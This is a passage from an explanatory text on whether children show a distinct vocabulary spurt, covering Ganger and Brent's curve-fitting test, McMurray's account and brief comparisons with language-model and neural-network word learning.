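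Model size could still matter. In OLMo, a far larger model, later checkpoints gained no more from each occurrence of an invented fact than earlier ones did, which agrees with Frank's result. However, the network that learned biographies did get better at learning about new people. A large model can also use a new word after reading its definition in the prompt, which κ doesn't capture because the weights stay the same. Frank points out that this ability usually appears only after training on far more language than a child ever hears.

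### Whether individual children have a vocabulary spurt

Learning can speed up without going through distinct stages. For decades, many psychologists believed that children learn words slowly until they know about 50, then suddenly start learning much faster. They called this the vocabulary spurt and attributed it to an insight, such as realizing that everything has a name.

Ganger and Brent argued in *Reexamining the Vocabulary Spurt* (2004) that the usual tests would find a spurt in any child. Under one common test, a child had a spurt once she learned ten new words in two and a half weeks. But an 18-year-old knows about 60,000 words, which means learning nearly ten new words a day on average, so every child must reach the test's threshold at some point, even if her learning speeds up gradually.

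They proposed that a true spurt needs a slow period, a lasting faster period, and a transition in which the rate changes more quickly than in either. To find one, they plotted new words per day against the number of words the child already knew. They then compared an S-shaped curve, which has such a transition, with a quadratic curve, which doesn't. The table gives both curves for one child, whose data they altered slightly for illustration.

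| Words already known | New words per day, S-shaped curve | New words per day, quadratic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| 45 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 60 | 1.86 | 1.57 |
| 75 | 1.90 | 2.40 |

The S-shaped curve fitted better than the alternative for only five of the 38 children. The other 33 learned faster and faster without a clear switch to a higher rate. Two curves can't represent every pattern, and a short or weak spurt might be lost in irregular data. But the result shifts the burden of proof to those who believe most children have a spurt.

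Some researchers still describe the spurt as an established fact. *Sociodemographic and Pre-Linguistic Factors in Early Vocabulary Acquisition* reports faster growth from about 17 months and interprets it as a new way of learning that begins at around 50 words. Its evidence is that an exponential curve fits the growth best. Such a curve speeds up continuously, with no transition between two rates, so by Ganger and Brent's definition this is evidence of acceleration but not of a spurt. *Parental Report via a Mobile App*, a plan for a study of children with one or two languages, adopts the stricter definition and expects only a minority to show a clear spurt.

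Vocabulary growth can also accelerate without the child learning any single word faster. Suppose 5 words take 12 months to learn, 20 take 15 months, 80 take 18 months and 200 take 21 months, and the child works on all of them from birth. Her vocabulary grows from 5 words to 25, 105 and then 305, because there are more hard words than easy ones. McMurray used this kind of argument in 2007 to explain the apparent vocabulary explosion without any change in the learner.

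The dispute affects what would count as a childlike model. *Self-organizing map models of language acquisition* describes DevLex-II, an older neural network that researchers trained on 591 words from the checklist to explain the spurt. If Ganger and Brent are right, a network that switches abruptly from slow to fast learning would resemble only a few children. Frank's formula has no such switch, because ability rises smoothly with the logarithm of age. Most toddlers seem to learn words at an increasing rate, but there is little evidence that they enter a new stage as they speed up.
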